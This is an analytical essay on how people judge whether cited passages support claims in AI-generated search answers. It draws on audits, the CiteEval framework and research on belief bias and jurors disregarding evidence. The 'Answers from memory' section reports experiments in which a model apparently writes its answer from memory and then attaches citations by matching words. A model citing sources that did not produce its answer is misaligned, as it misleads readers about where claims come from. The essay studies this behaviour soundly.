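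Health was the best category in Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's audit, with 94.8% of claims supported, so the subject matter doesn't explain the gap. The questions probably explain some of it. Agnoli and colleagues took theirs from a set of realistic health conversations, and half were longer than 31 words, while most trending searches are a few words long. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery also used a looser definition of support. They accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview backed it, whereas Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages cited for that particular statement. The stricter test is closer to what a reader finds after clicking the link beside a sentence.

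None of this shows whether citations have improved since 2023, because the products, questions and methods have all changed. But unsupported claims are still common enough to be worth measuring.

### Annotators who know different things

Labels that rest on outside knowledge are also likely to be less reliable. All the annotators can read the same passage, but each knows different things, and nobody records what knowledge they used. A new team may therefore get different results without anyone being able to say why.

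One of the health questions came from a parent whose child had bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared in none of the cited pages. Agnoli and colleagues marked the statement as unsupported, and so did their classifier. Many people have heard this advice, so a coder who relied on memory might have assumed that any page about head injuries would include it, while a coder who had never heard it would have had to check the pages.

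Annotators can agree closely when they use only the source and precise rules. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery asked two people to sort 100 claims into five categories by comparing them with the cited text, and their kappa was 0.94. Medical quality is harder to judge consistently. Agnoli and colleagues' coders had no clinical training, so the study used a model to grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. In a sample of 3,000 earlier examples, the physicians' agreement on whether answers met such criteria was only 0.681 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

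These figures come from different tasks and measures, so they don't isolate the effect of outside knowledge. The sample of 100 claims also had equal numbers from each category, which tends to raise kappa. A proper test would give the same claims to two groups of annotators and let only one group use outside knowledge.

The argument about reliability doesn't justify the rule without the argument about readers, because annotators with the same background can agree on labels that would mislead everyone else, like the golf fans who accept a green jacket as proof of a Masters win.

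Experts who notice an error in a source should be able to report it separately from the label, which records only whether the source supports the claim. Suppose a page recommends checking a patient's blood every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days, and an overview repeats the advice and cites the page. A pharmacist should mark the claim as supported, since the page does say this, but should also be able to report that the advice is dangerous. If the pharmacist chose "not supported" as a warning, the developer would look for a faulty citation when the error is in the source.

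Such errors aren't rare. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, the physicians' criteria included a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid for 2,065 overviews, and 22.2% of these overviews contained at least one such claim. The objection is therefore a good reason to add a label for truth, or at least a way to flag errors, but not to change the support label.

### Good support from bad sources

A passage can fully support a claim and still be a bad source. Annotators can judge support by comparing the claim with the passage, but judging trustworthiness takes facts that are often missing from the passage, such as who published it, when, and who paid for it. A developer can fix a mismatched citation by choosing another passage or rewriting the claim, but fixing bad sources means changing what the system searches or how it ranks the results. If annotators marked both problems as "not supported",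 the developer couldn't tell which one to fix.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that the credibility of an overview's sources was largely independent of whether its claims were supported. They scored websites' credibility using expert and public ratings, with the news agency Reuters at 1.0 and Facebook at about 0.4. Overviews that cited more credible sites weren't reliably better supported, so Google can't fix unsupported claims just by choosing better sources.

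Researchers disagree about whether AI Overviews cite good sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery scored the cited sites as more credible on average than the sites on the first page of ordinary results, but this advantage disappeared when they counted only the top five results. Agnoli and colleagues checked individual pages for signs of quality, such as qualified authors and disclosed funding, and found that the cited pages did slightly worse than the top five ordinary results on four of six criteria. If annotators had to consider source quality when judging whether a source supports a claim, their labels would reflect this disagreement.

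Annotators would also have to judge things they can't see. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how sources get into AI answers, describes an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos in which a detector classified about 16% of 19,154 pages as AI-generated. Readers may well want to know whether a cited page is AI-generated, but a person comparing one passage with one claim can't easily tell, and an AI-generated passage can state a fact as clearly as any other.

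Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, argue that citation assessments should nevertheless consider source quality. In their example, a system explains inertia and cites what seems to be the script of a science fiction film, although it had also retrieved a passage from a physics textbook. The script supports the statement, so it would pass the "according to" test. But their annotators can propose replacing it with the textbook and record why, then rate the original citation from 1 to 5.

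Recording the reason is useful, but the rating combines several problems. The example with the film script gets a 4, and so does a sentence missing one potentially relevant citation. Someone who sees only the average score can't tell whether a system chooses poor sources or leaves citations out. Source quality should have a separate label, which other annotators could provide.

### Answers from memory

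Some models answer from memory and attach a citation afterwards, which is another reason to forbid outside knowledge. Annotators who judged only whether a claim was true would approve many of these answers, and the developer might never learn that the citations had little to do with them. Comparing each claim with its cited passage reveals when the passage doesn't support it.

Wallat and colleagues tested how readily a model attaches such citations. They used Command R+, which the company Cohere had trained to give answers with sources, and questions that people had typed into Google. The model first answered each question using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase from the answer that the model had cited a source for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't support the answer,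 so they took a citation to the altered document as a sign that the model already had its answer and was matching words.

When they altered a random document and the phrase appeared again in the new answer, the model cited that document for the phrase in 12% of cases. The figure was 57% for documents that the model had considered relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

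The difference suggests that the model was doing more than matching words. But an article about large penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" comes closer to answering a question about the largest penguin than an article about tax law with the same ending, so some of the citations may reflect a generous reading of a relevant document instead of an answer from memory. The experiment covered only one model, from 2024, but it still shows that a citation is weak evidence of where an answer came from.

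Newer results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews without citations did about as well on the physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness as overviews with them (40.4% and 39.2% of the available points). An overview's score was also unrelated to how well the cited pages supported its statements. Gemini may be answering largely from memory, or adding citations after writing the answer. But 89% of the lost accuracy points were for missing content, which even perfect citations wouldn't supply.

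If a model answers from memory and cites a page that happens to support the answer, "supported" is still the right label, because the reader can check the claim against the page. The label therefore doesn't show whether the page influenced the answer. To find that out, developers need experiments, such as changing the relevant fact in the page and seeing whether the answer or its citation changes.

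### When the answer draws on more than the passages

*CiteEval* also challenges the rule. It argues that answers draw on the user's question, on earlier sentences and on the model's own knowledge, so annotators who see only the cited passage will penalise sentences that no retrieved passage could support. Annotators traced the sentences in 1,200 model-written answers to their likely origins. They attributed 87.0% to the retrieved passages, 9.3% to earlier sentences in the answer, 3.1% to the model's knowledge and 0.6% to the question. They then rated citations only for sentences that came at least partly from the retrieved passages.

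This change to the rule makes sense for sentences that repeat the question. For example, "You're asking about the significance of Newton's First Law of Motion" adds no new information, so it needs no source.

Sentences that follow from earlier ones also justify a change to the "according to" test. One answer concludes that an Oreo without its filling has 21.6 calories, which the system calculated from numbers it had already given. The test lets annotators use earlier text to interpret a claim. In cases like this, they should also be able to use it as evidence, provided they first check that the earlier numbers have support. Otherwise, an invented figure could make the calculations based on it look supported.

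Sentences that draw on the model's own knowledge are a different case. In another example from *CiteEval*, the model gives the molecular formula of phenol when the retrieved passages mention only its molar mass. Xu, Qi and colleagues reason that no retrieved passage could support this sentence, so there is no citation to rate. But the formula is a factual claim that readers who don't know chemistry can't check. If the system cited an irrelevant passage for it, the sentence would still go unrated, and the annotators would miss the kind of citation that Wallat and colleagues worry about.

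The exemption also rewards splitting up sentences that mix supported claims with claims from the model's memory. *CiteEval* discusses a sentence that compares two pieces of network equipment, a hub and a switch. The cited passage supports the part about the hub, but the part about the switch comes from the model's memory. The sentence can't get the top rating because readers can't verify all of it. If the system split it in two, the first sentence could get full marks and the second would drop out of the average. The score would rise although readers could check no more than before. Factual claims from memory should therefore stay in the evaluation and count as unsupported.

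Xu, Qi and colleagues report that their automatic metric matches human ratings better than earlier metrics do. Its correlation with the ratings of individual sentences was 0.731, compared with 0.607 for the best metric based on support. But the raters had followed *CiteEval*'s own guidelines, so the result shows that the metric applies those guidelines well but doesn't test whether the guidelines are right.

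*CiteEval* makes a stronger case for showing annotators all the retrieved passages. Without them, nobody can tell whether a system that gave a partly supporting citation overlooked a better one. That information would help a developer improve the system. But users of commercial search engines usually see only the cited pages, as Xu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge, so this information belongs in a separate rating of how well the system chose its citations.

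## Whether people can set aside what they know

Guidelines that limit annotators to the cited passage rely on people's ability to disregard their own knowledge when asked. Psychologists have tested this ability in students, mock jurors and judges, but rarely in annotators. Most people manage it only partly. They often fail when a conclusion is believable and compatible with the text but doesn't follow from it. Annotators face much the same problem when a claim is true but the cited passage doesn't support it.

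### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true, when the task is to judge whether it follows. Evans, Barston and Pollard measured it in three experiments with students at Plymouth Polytechnic in England (*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, 1983). In the first, 24 undergraduates each read four passages of about 80 words, written like news articles. They had to assume that everything in a passage was true and answer yes only if a given conclusion necessarily followed.

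One passage, about working dogs, stated that no highly trained dogs are vicious and that some police dogs are vicious. The question was whether it follows that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs. It doesn't, because every highly trained dog could be a police dog, but most people believe the conclusion anyway. It does follow that some police dogs are not highly trained, which people find harder to believe.

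The table shows how often students accepted each kind of conclusion, with the closest equivalent in citation labelling.

| Conclusion | Equivalent claim | First experiment (24 students) | Second (64) | Third (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, believable | True and supported | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Follows, unbelievable | False but supported | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Doesn't follow, believable | True but unsupported | 92% | 66% | 67% |
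| Doesn't follow, unbelievable | False and unsupported | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. The later results were less extreme, but students still accepted about two-thirds of the believable conclusions they should have rejected.

The second experiment tested whether the surrounding prose had distracted people from the important statements. One group of 16 saw only those statements and showed the same bias. In the third experiment, Evans and colleagues strengthened the instructions, telling students to decide whether the conclusion followed from the information given, "and this information only". Annotation guidelines use very similar wording. Students accepted 67% of the believable conclusions that didn't follow, compared with 66% under the milder wording of the second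 experiment. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, but the stricter version clearly didn't remove the bias.

Participants in a more recent study, *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, were given a similar instruction to consider only the information in each item. The result was also similar, with participants answering 99% of the problems correctly when belief agreed with logic and 55% when the two conflicted.

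The students in Plymouth also resisted conclusions that followed but seemed false, though less strongly. This may be partly because other people had rated the unbelievable conclusions only about a point below the middle of a seven-point scale, while rating the believable ones close to the top. An annotator who is certain that the Eiffel Tower was finished in 1889 may have more trouble labeling "1899" as supported than the students had accepting an odd statement about police dogs.

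Some of the students reasoned aloud. Those who mentioned the passage before the conclusion accepted 54% of the believable conclusions that didn't follow, compared with 73% for those who mentioned only the conclusion and 78% for those who mentioned the conclusion before the passage. Reading the claim first may therefore encourage belief bias, although careful reasoners may simply be more likely to start with the passage.

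The same person may follow the text on one item and their beliefs on the next, so a project may not be able to prevent most errors by screening out a few biased people. In the third experiment, each student judged two conclusions that followed logically but were hard to believe. Of the 16 who accepted the first, nine accepted the second, and of the 16 who rejected the first, eight accepted the second. This evidence is only suggestive because there were so few students.

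These students showed the bias even with the text in front of them, so giving annotators the text doesn't prevent it by itself. But the students were new to the task and solved only four or eight problems each. The problems were also harder than most citation checks, and difficulty seems to matter. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) asked people to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" by choosing between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". People did well on these, and whether the right answer was believable made no statistically significant difference. In the same research, belief strongly affected people's answers on arguments like those Evans and colleagues used.

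This is encouraging for false claims that a passage states outright, such as a date copied from a page with a misprint. It is less informative about true but unsupported claims, because the text about puddles always determines the answer, while an annotator judging an unsupported claim has to notice that the passage doesn't establish whether the claim is true.

### A change in reasoning or a change in threshold

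Researchers agree that belief bias exists but disagree about what causes it. In the first Plymouth experiment, students accepted valid arguments 38 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, but no more often when it was believable. According to most later theories, this pattern means that people reason better about conclusions they disbelieve. One such theory is that people accept believable conclusions and examine only the others.

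Dube and colleagues challenged this in 2010. On their account, a reader forms an impression of how strong an argument is and says "valid" if the impression passes a threshold. A believable conclusion lowers the threshold. If the threshold falls far enough, the reader calls nearly every argument valid, even though they can tell valid and invalid arguments apart as well as before.

*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) tested the two accounts by reanalysing 22 studies with 993 participants, who had also rated their confidence. Confidence ratings help because people can give two arguments the same answer with different degrees of certainty. Across the studies, believability didn't generally change people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, which supports Dube and colleagues. But the effect of belief seemed to depend on the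 person's reasoning ability, so the threshold account may not fit everyone.

The error in citation labels is the same on either account, but the remedy may differ. If annotators simply apply a lower threshold to familiar claims, warning them to be stricter about those claims will lead them to reject more true but unsupported claims, and also some true claims that their passages do support. The warning would correct the average without making individual labels much more accurate. A lower threshold would also distort comparisons between systems, since a system that made more familiar claims would get more undeserved credit.

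### The curse of knowledge

The "according to" test asks annotators to imagine a generic hearer, who may know less than they do. People who know something are bad at judging how things look to someone who doesn't. The economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this difficulty the curse of knowledge in a 1989 paper. In the experiments it describes, better-informed people had to predict the judgments of less-informed ones, and they couldn't ignore what they knew even when it was in their interest to do so. Trading in an experimental market reduced the resulting error by about half.

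Instructions seem to help less. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people how historical events had turned out and asked them to estimate the chances of each outcome as if they didn't know. They still rated the actual outcome as more likely than people who hadn't been told did. In later work with general-knowledge questions, Fischhoff tried explaining this bias to participants and urging them to work harder, but neither removed it.

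Knowledge can also change how a passage reads. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) reprints a paragraph from research by John Bransford and Marcia Johnson. It describes a procedure in which one arranges things into groups, avoids doing too many at once and may have to go elsewhere "due to lack of facilities". The paragraph makes little sense until the reader learns that its title is "washing clothes". Every sentence is then clear, and the reader can't go back to finding it obscure. If a system cited this paragraph for a claim about laundry, an annotator who had already worked out the subject might honestly believe that the paragraph identified it.

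Fischhoff's participants had no record of their earlier state of mind, but an annotator can check the passage for words that support the claim. This check works well when the claim includes a date or name that the passage lacks. It works less well when the passage is vague, because the words an annotator points to may support the claim only for someone who already knows what they refer to.

### Jurors told to disregard evidence

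Courts rely on people's ability to set knowledge aside. If a witness mentions something that the rules of evidence exclude, the judge tells the jury to disregard it. Researchers usually study such instructions with mock jurors, who read or watch an invented case and give a verdict. They compare the verdicts of jurors who learned of the excluded evidence with those of jurors who didn't.

Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and instructing jurors to ignore it didn't reliably cancel the effect. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025), which discusses the analysis for lawyers, reports the analysis's conclusion that general instructions to limit the use of evidence are inadequate.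 Jurors may comply more when the judge gives a reason.

The reason people are given for disregarding evidence can make a large difference to whether they do. Wistrich and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers in which college students read about a man accused of two murders. In one group, the students saw only weak evidence, and 24% found him guilty. A second group also learned of a recorded phone call in which he incriminated himself, which the judge allowed, and 79% found him guilty. In a third group, the judge excluded the call because the recording was too unclear to make out, and 24% found him guilty. In a fourth, the judge excluded it because the police had no warrant, and 55% found him guilty.

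So the students could disregard evidence they had reason to doubt, though many kept using evidence that was forbidden but probably true. Annotators' knowledge is usually of the second kind. Someone who knows that *Carousel* opened in 1945 has no reason to doubt it just because a passage about Liverpool Football Club omits the year. At best, guidelines can explain that the fact doesn't count because the reader of the citation may not know it. Even that may not help much, since a 1995 experiment by Kerri Pickel found that jurors were worse at disregarding evidence when the judge explained the legal reason for doing so.

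Instructions can also backfire. In an early experiment from the University of Chicago's jury project, juries that learned the defendant had insurance awarded the plaintiff $37,000 on average. When the defence objected and the judge told the jury to disregard the insurance, the average rose to $46,000, probably because the objection drew attention to it. But other studies found no such effect, and in some of them jurors overcompensated.

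Wistrich and colleagues conclude from these mixed results that people find it easier to disregard information when they don't need it to reach a sound decision, when it isn't vivid or emotional, when they aren't under heavy mental load and, most importantly, when they have reason to distrust it. Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) found that unusual evidence is also harder to ignore. In both of their experiments, mock jurors ignored neutral evidence that the judge had excluded, but unusual evidence still pushed them towards conviction after it was excluded.

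Most facts that annotators have to set aside, such as the length of a film trilogy, are dull, which should help. Annotators also face less moral pressure than jurors deciding whether to free a probable murderer. But paid annotators often work quickly through long lists, and their knowledge is usually trustworthy, which can make it harder to ignore. They will probably have the most trouble when they need outside information to decide on a label. In a 1973 study by Stanley Sue and colleagues, an inadmissible recording influenced mock jurors when the other evidence was weak and had no effect when it was strong. If that carries over to annotation, outside knowledge will have little effect when a passage states the claim plainly and the most effect when the passage almost supports it.

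The annotator's task is also harder than the juror's. A judge can tell jurors exactly which recording to disregard, but guidelines can only include a general instruction to disregard what annotators already know, so annotators have to notice for themselves that a fact came from memory.

### Judges told to disregard evidence

Judges are in some ways a better comparison than jurors, because they are trained, understand why the rules exist and make such decisions regularly. Wistrich and colleagues gave trial judges seven hypothetical cases in which some judges saw inadmissible information and others didn't.

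Five kinds of information that judges should have set aside influenced their decisions: a settlement demand, a confidential conversation between a lawyer and client, an alleged rape victim's sexual history, a plaintiff's criminal record, and information that prosecutors had promised not to use. Some judges relied on the information even after ruling it inadmissible themselves.

The judges did better in the other two cases. One involved a statement obtained in violation of the defendant's right to a lawyer. *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), a blog post about the research, reports that 17.7% of judges who didn't know about the statement convicted, compared with 20.7% of those who had heard and suppressed it. The difference wasn't statistically significant. In the other case, the judges had to decide whether the police had good enough grounds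 for a search, and knowing what the search had found didn't noticeably affect their answers. That task is close to Fischhoff's, and the judges did better than his participants.

Wistrich and colleagues note that both successes directly involved constitutional rights. Judges may take those rules especially seriously, or have more practice applying them. Either explanation would be somewhat encouraging for annotators, who can practise a single rule on hundreds of items. But annotators typically get days of training, while judges have had years, and the five failures show that even expertise and a sincere attempt to comply aren't enough.

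### Reading questions without the passage

Reading tests provide a different kind of evidence. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, included passages followed by multiple-choice questions about them. *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues, 1990) reports two experiments with 197 college students in which some of the tests omitted the passages. Without them, students still scored well above chance, and those with higher verbal SAT scores did better.

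The College Board revised the test soon afterwards, but the problem persisted. Donald Powers and Susan Wilson gave 350 high-school students new-style questions without the passages and compared their scores with those of 10,000 students who had taken a trial version of the test. Viadero (1994) reports in *Testing Column* that the 350 students beat chance but did worse than the 10,000, by up to 21 percentage points on some questions. A later study, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, again found scores well above chance and classed more than 60% of the questions as flawed.

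In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) asked students how they had answered the questions without the passages. The students most often said that they had chosen answers consistent with the other questions, or had worked out the passage's theme from the whole set. These strategies were also the most successful, so the students' success doesn't necessarily mean that they already knew the answers. The strategies require skill in reading and reasoning, and an annotator who sees one claim beside one passage has little opportunity to use them.

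General knowledge does help people answer some reading tests. Liusie and Raina (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, identified questions that a computer model could answer without the passage and found that people often could too. Carefully written questions can prevent this. For *PoTeC*, a collection of eye movements recorded while people read German texts, the researchers gave their four-option questions to people who hadn't seen the texts. Whatever their background, these people scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

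These tests show that a high score doesn't prove that people used the text. They don't show that people who have read a passage can't stick to it, because nobody in the critical groups had a passage to read. When most true claims have good citations, accurate support labels don't prove that annotators used the passages either. Suppose that, out of 100 claims, 80 are true and supported, 10 are true but unsupported, and 10 are false and unsupported. An annotator who never opened a passage and labelled every true claim as supported would be right 90% of the time and have a kappa of about 0.62 with the correct labels, but would mislabel all 10 true but unsupported claims.

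### What is known about annotators

There is little direct evidence on whether annotators can set aside what they know. Some projects try to limit the influence of prior knowledge but don't measure it. Annotators for *AmbiFC* (2021), a dataset for checking claims against Wikipedia, were told not to use world knowledge. The organisers also split each page into separate tasks and assigned them in random order, partly to limit bias from prior knowledge. But they didn't compare the results with labels made without these precautions.

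*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) argues that crowdworkers may be especially prone to belief bias because they earn more by working fast. It also argues that neutral material, such as Wikipedia passages, may prompt less careful reasoning than material that offends people. Both arguments are plausible and apply to citation labelling, but the study's experiments were about how people evaluate explanations of a model's behaviour.

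In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), annotators judging whether one sentence follows from another tended to accept a sentence that matched the original except for an added phrase such as "said in the report". They also tended to accept sentences that shared many words with the original. For example, when a text described white townsfolk making something sound convincing, annotators accepted that the townsfolk themselves found it convincing. Both mistakes can happen without outside knowledge, so wrongly labeling a claim as supported isn't by itself evidence that an annotator used outside knowledge.

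People also differ in how much outside knowledge they use. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) classified the reasons annotators gave for such judgments. One annotator drew on inferences from world knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16%. Tasks of this kind usually permit common knowledge, so the first annotator wasn't necessarily breaking a rule. But if a project forbade outside knowledge, that annotator would have to change their habits more than the other two.

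The most useful experiment would vary what annotators know while keeping the claims, passages and guidelines the same. No published study appears to have done this for citation support. Two come close:

- *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024) compared lay annotators with biomedical experts on medical claims. When two lay annotators both judged a claim supported, they had used at least one document in common 48% of the time, compared with 33% for experts. But the annotators searched for their own evidence, so differences in their verdicts could come from the documents as well as from what they knew.
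- *Show me the evidence* (2026) asked participants how much they had known about each of eight real claims before checking them with an AI system's help. Familiarity didn't appear to affect the main findings. The researchers only measured it, though, and the participants were judging whether claims were true, where prior knowledge is allowed.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could teach half the annotators one set of obscure facts and the other half a different set, then ask everyone to label claims about both that are true but not supported by the cited evidence. If annotators marked claims as supported more often when they had been taught the relevant facts, the difference would measure knowledge leakage. Until someone runs such a test, the size of the effect in trained annotators is unknown, and the rates from the Plymouth students are a poor guide to it.

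## When annotators recognise the source

Annotators often recall one fact at a time, such as the year a musical opened. But when they recognise where a passage comes from, they may remember much more at once, perhaps the rest of a novel, a Bible story learnt in childhood, or how a news event turned out. They can then fill in from memory what the cited passage leaves out.

Suppose a system generates the claim that the last ghost in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* shows Scrooge his own grave, and cites a passage that ends "The Spirit stood among the graves, and pointed down to One." The claim is true, but the passage doesn't support it, because Scrooge doesn't read the name on the stone until several paragraphs later. A reader who didn't know the story couldn't tell whose grave it was. Most annotators would recognise the story, and many would hardly notice that the passage stops too early.

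Retrieval systems can easily produce passages like this because they store books in short pieces. *Reading Between the Chapters* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about novels and cuts each chapter into chunks of about 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words. A claim may depend on a fact in the next chunk.

Annotators can recognise the event a source describes even without names. An article about a huge container ship stuck sideways across a canal will remind many readers of the *Ever Given*, even if it doesn't name the ship or the canal. A reporter writing on the second day couldn't have known how long the blockage would last. But annotators may accept a claim that tugs freed the ship after six days because they remember it.

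With scripture, people may not know which details are in the text. Matthew's Gospel mentions wise men who bring gold, frankincense and myrrh, but doesn't give their number. An annotator who grew up with nativity plays may accept the claim that three wise men visited Jesus and feel sure that they just read the number.

Some effects of prior knowledge happen too fast for an annotator to prevent. In *Regression analyses of event-related brain potentials*, Troyer (2026) reanalysed brain recordings from people reading about Harry Potter's world. One sentence about who runs the wizards' bank ended with "goblins" (correct), "werewolves" (wrong, but from the same world) or the name of a spell. About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, the brain produces a response that is smaller when the word is easier to process in its context. The response was smallest for the correct words, larger for the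 related ones and largest for the unrelated ones. Both differences were larger in people who knew more about Harry Potter.

Readers who know a fictional world draw on that knowledge within half a second, and they process even a wrong word from that world more easily than an unrelated one. But the experiment measured how easily they processed words, and they did not have to judge whether a passage supported a claim. An annotator can still check the passage after a claim starts to feel familiar.

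### False memories and film versions

Recognition can also make a supported claim look wrong. Dorothy wears silver shoes in L. Frank Baum's *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, but they are ruby slippers in the 1939 film. An annotator who knows only the film may reject "Dorothy's shoes are silver" even though the cited page of the novel supports it.

In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (2009), Butler, Zaromb and colleagues had people study accurate history texts and watch clips from popular films on the same subjects. Each clip agreed with the text on some points and contradicted it on others. A week later, the participants took a test on what the texts had said. Where the film had contradicted the text, they gave the film's version as much as half the time, Times Higher Education reports, even after a general warning that such films can be inaccurate. Some wrongly remembered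 reading the film's version in the text, according to the British Psychological Society.

Warnings about particular errors worked much better, and people who received them almost always gave the text's version. In a 2012 follow-up with the same main title, *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning*, Umanath, Butler and Marsh asked participants to look for errors themselves, but participants absorbed just as much misinformation. Some repeated an error on the test even though they had spotted it while watching. Telling them afterwards what the errors were reduced the problem substantially.

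Annotators usually have the passage in front of them, so they should do better than people tested a week later. Anyone who looks at the page from Baum's novel will see the word "silver". The film experiments are more relevant when the source is too long to reread and annotators rely partly on memory. In those cases, a general reminder to ignore film versions probably won't be enough. A list of the differences between the film and the book might work, but somebody has to compile one for every adapted work.

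### How recognition distorts a comparison

Recognition affects some systems' scores more than others. Suppose systems A and B each make 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false and unsupported. Of A's remaining claims, 600 are supported and 200 are true but unsupported. Of B's, 400 are supported and 400 are true but unsupported. The correct support rates are 60% for A and 40% for B.

Suppose that annotators recognise half the sources. When they do, they wrongly accept 40% of the true but unsupported claims from memory, and they make no other mistakes. For system A, they recognise the source of 100 such claims and accept 40 of them, so measured support is 640 out of 1,000, or 64%. For system B, they recognise the source of 200 and accept 80, so measured support is 48%. Both scores are too high, but B's has risen twice as much because B has twice as many true but unsupported claims. The gap between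 the systems shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16.

The result can be written as a formula:

measured support = S + r × q × U

Here S is the share of claims that are supported, U is the share that are true but unsupported, r is the share of sources that annotators recognise, and q is the share of true but unsupported claims that they label as supported when they recognise the source. In the example, r × q is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so annotators label a fifth of each system's true but unsupported claims as supported.

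The two systems may also cite different kinds of source, such as famous books in one and little-known reports in the other. The table keeps q at 40% and varies which sources the annotators recognise.

| Sources that annotators recognise | System A | System B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Half of each system's | 64% | 48% | 16 |
| All of each system's | 68% | 56% | 12 |
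| All of A's and none of B's | 68% | 40% | 28 |
| None of A's and all of B's | 60% | 56% | 4 |

The better system stays ahead in every row, but the order can reverse. Suppose each of two systems makes 1,000 claims. The first has 500 supported claims and 50 true but unsupported ones, and the second has 450 and 400. If annotators again accept a fifth of the true but unsupported claims, the first system scores 51% and the second 53%, even though the first has more supported claims. A developer who chose the second system would get one that is usually right but often cites passages that don't support its claims.

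Errors in the other direction don't always make the comparison more accurate. If annotators also rejected 5% of the supported claims whose source they recognised, perhaps because they remembered a film version that differed, the original scores would fall from 64% and 48% to 62.5% and 47%. Both would be closer to the correct figures, but the gap between them would shrink further, from 16 points to 15.5.

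### Why agreement can stay high

Checking whether annotators agree won't reveal many of these errors. Suppose two annotators label system A's claims, recognise the same half of the sources, and make only the errors described above. If both mislabel the same 40 claims, they still agree on all 1,000 labels and kappa is 1.

They might instead be misled independently, each accepting 40 of the 100 claims at risk. They would then disagree on about 48 claims, and kappa would still be about 0.90. Real annotators are probably somewhere in between, because everyone who knows *A Christmas Carol* remembers the grave, but fewer remember minor characters.

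Replacing one of them with somebody who recognises none of the sources would produce 40 disagreements and a kappa of about 0.92. That is close to 0.90 and lower than the perfect score of the two people with identical memories, even though half the labels now come from an annotator who made no mistakes. A project that chose its annotators by how well they agreed could drop the most accurate one.

Hiring more people who know the same works doesn't help much. If five annotators were misled independently and the majority decided, they would accept about 32 of the 100 claims at risk, compared with 40 for a single annotator. If the same claims misled them all, the majority would accept all 40.

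People can share false memories too. Association for Psychological Science's *Americans Recognize ‘Past Presidents’ Who Never Were* describes a test in which 326 people on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where Liu and colleagues recruited their annotators, picked out past US presidents from a list of names. More of them picked Alexander Hamilton than picked several real presidents. Two annotators who share that false memory could agree that a passage about Hamilton's career supports the claim that he was president.

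### Studies that hire people who know the books

Some researchers deliberately recruit annotators who know the source. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) wanted to check model-written summaries of 26 books, nearly all of them novels. The books averaged about 121,000 tokens, and paying people to read them just for this task would have cost too much, so Kim and colleagues hired 14 people who said they had already read them for pleasure. Most of the books had come out in 2023 or 2024, which made it less likely that the models had seen them in training.

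The annotators labelled 3,158 claims as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They could search the full text, gave reasons for their labels and quoted evidence where they could. But the instructions told them they shouldn't need to reread the book to judge most claims. The work took about 11 hours per book and paid $200.

In *FABLES*, the source is the whole book, so annotators who remember the plot are remembering the evidence. Outside knowledge would be something that isn't in the book, such as its place in a series. When the source is a 300-word passage, having read the other chapters gives an annotator no legitimate help, so recruiting people who have already read the book, as *FABLES* did, would be a poor choice for most citation work.

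Even in *FABLES*, knowledge from outside the books affected some labels. One summary called *Wildfire* the first book in the Icebreaker series. The annotator marked this as unfaithful, commenting that the book doesn't say so and that it is actually the second. It is the second, but if the book doesn't mention its place in the series, an annotator limited to the text should have chosen "can't verify". Outside information of this kind made up 5.7% of the reasons for the unfaithful labels that Kim and colleagues analysed. They didn't analyse accepted claims this way. If a summary had called *Wildfire* the second book, the annotator might have used the same knowledge to accept the claim, and the analysis would have missed it.

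The annotators' comments also suggest that they often decided on a label before finding evidence for it. One was "able to tell right away whether the claim was true or false" but sometimes had trouble finding a quotation to prove it. This is understandable for broad claims about a book's themes, where the only adequate evidence may be the whole book. The quotations the annotators did find often gave too little context for someone who hadn't read the book to check the label.

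Kim and colleagues found a second reader for two of the books. The two readers of each book gave the same label to 91.3% of 115 claims, with a kappa of 0.621. The study also found 46 pairs of claims that appeared in different wording in the first and last summaries an annotator judged, and the labels matched in every pair. The annotators were therefore fairly consistent, but they had all read the books, so neither result shows whether someone relying on the text alone would have chosen the same labels.

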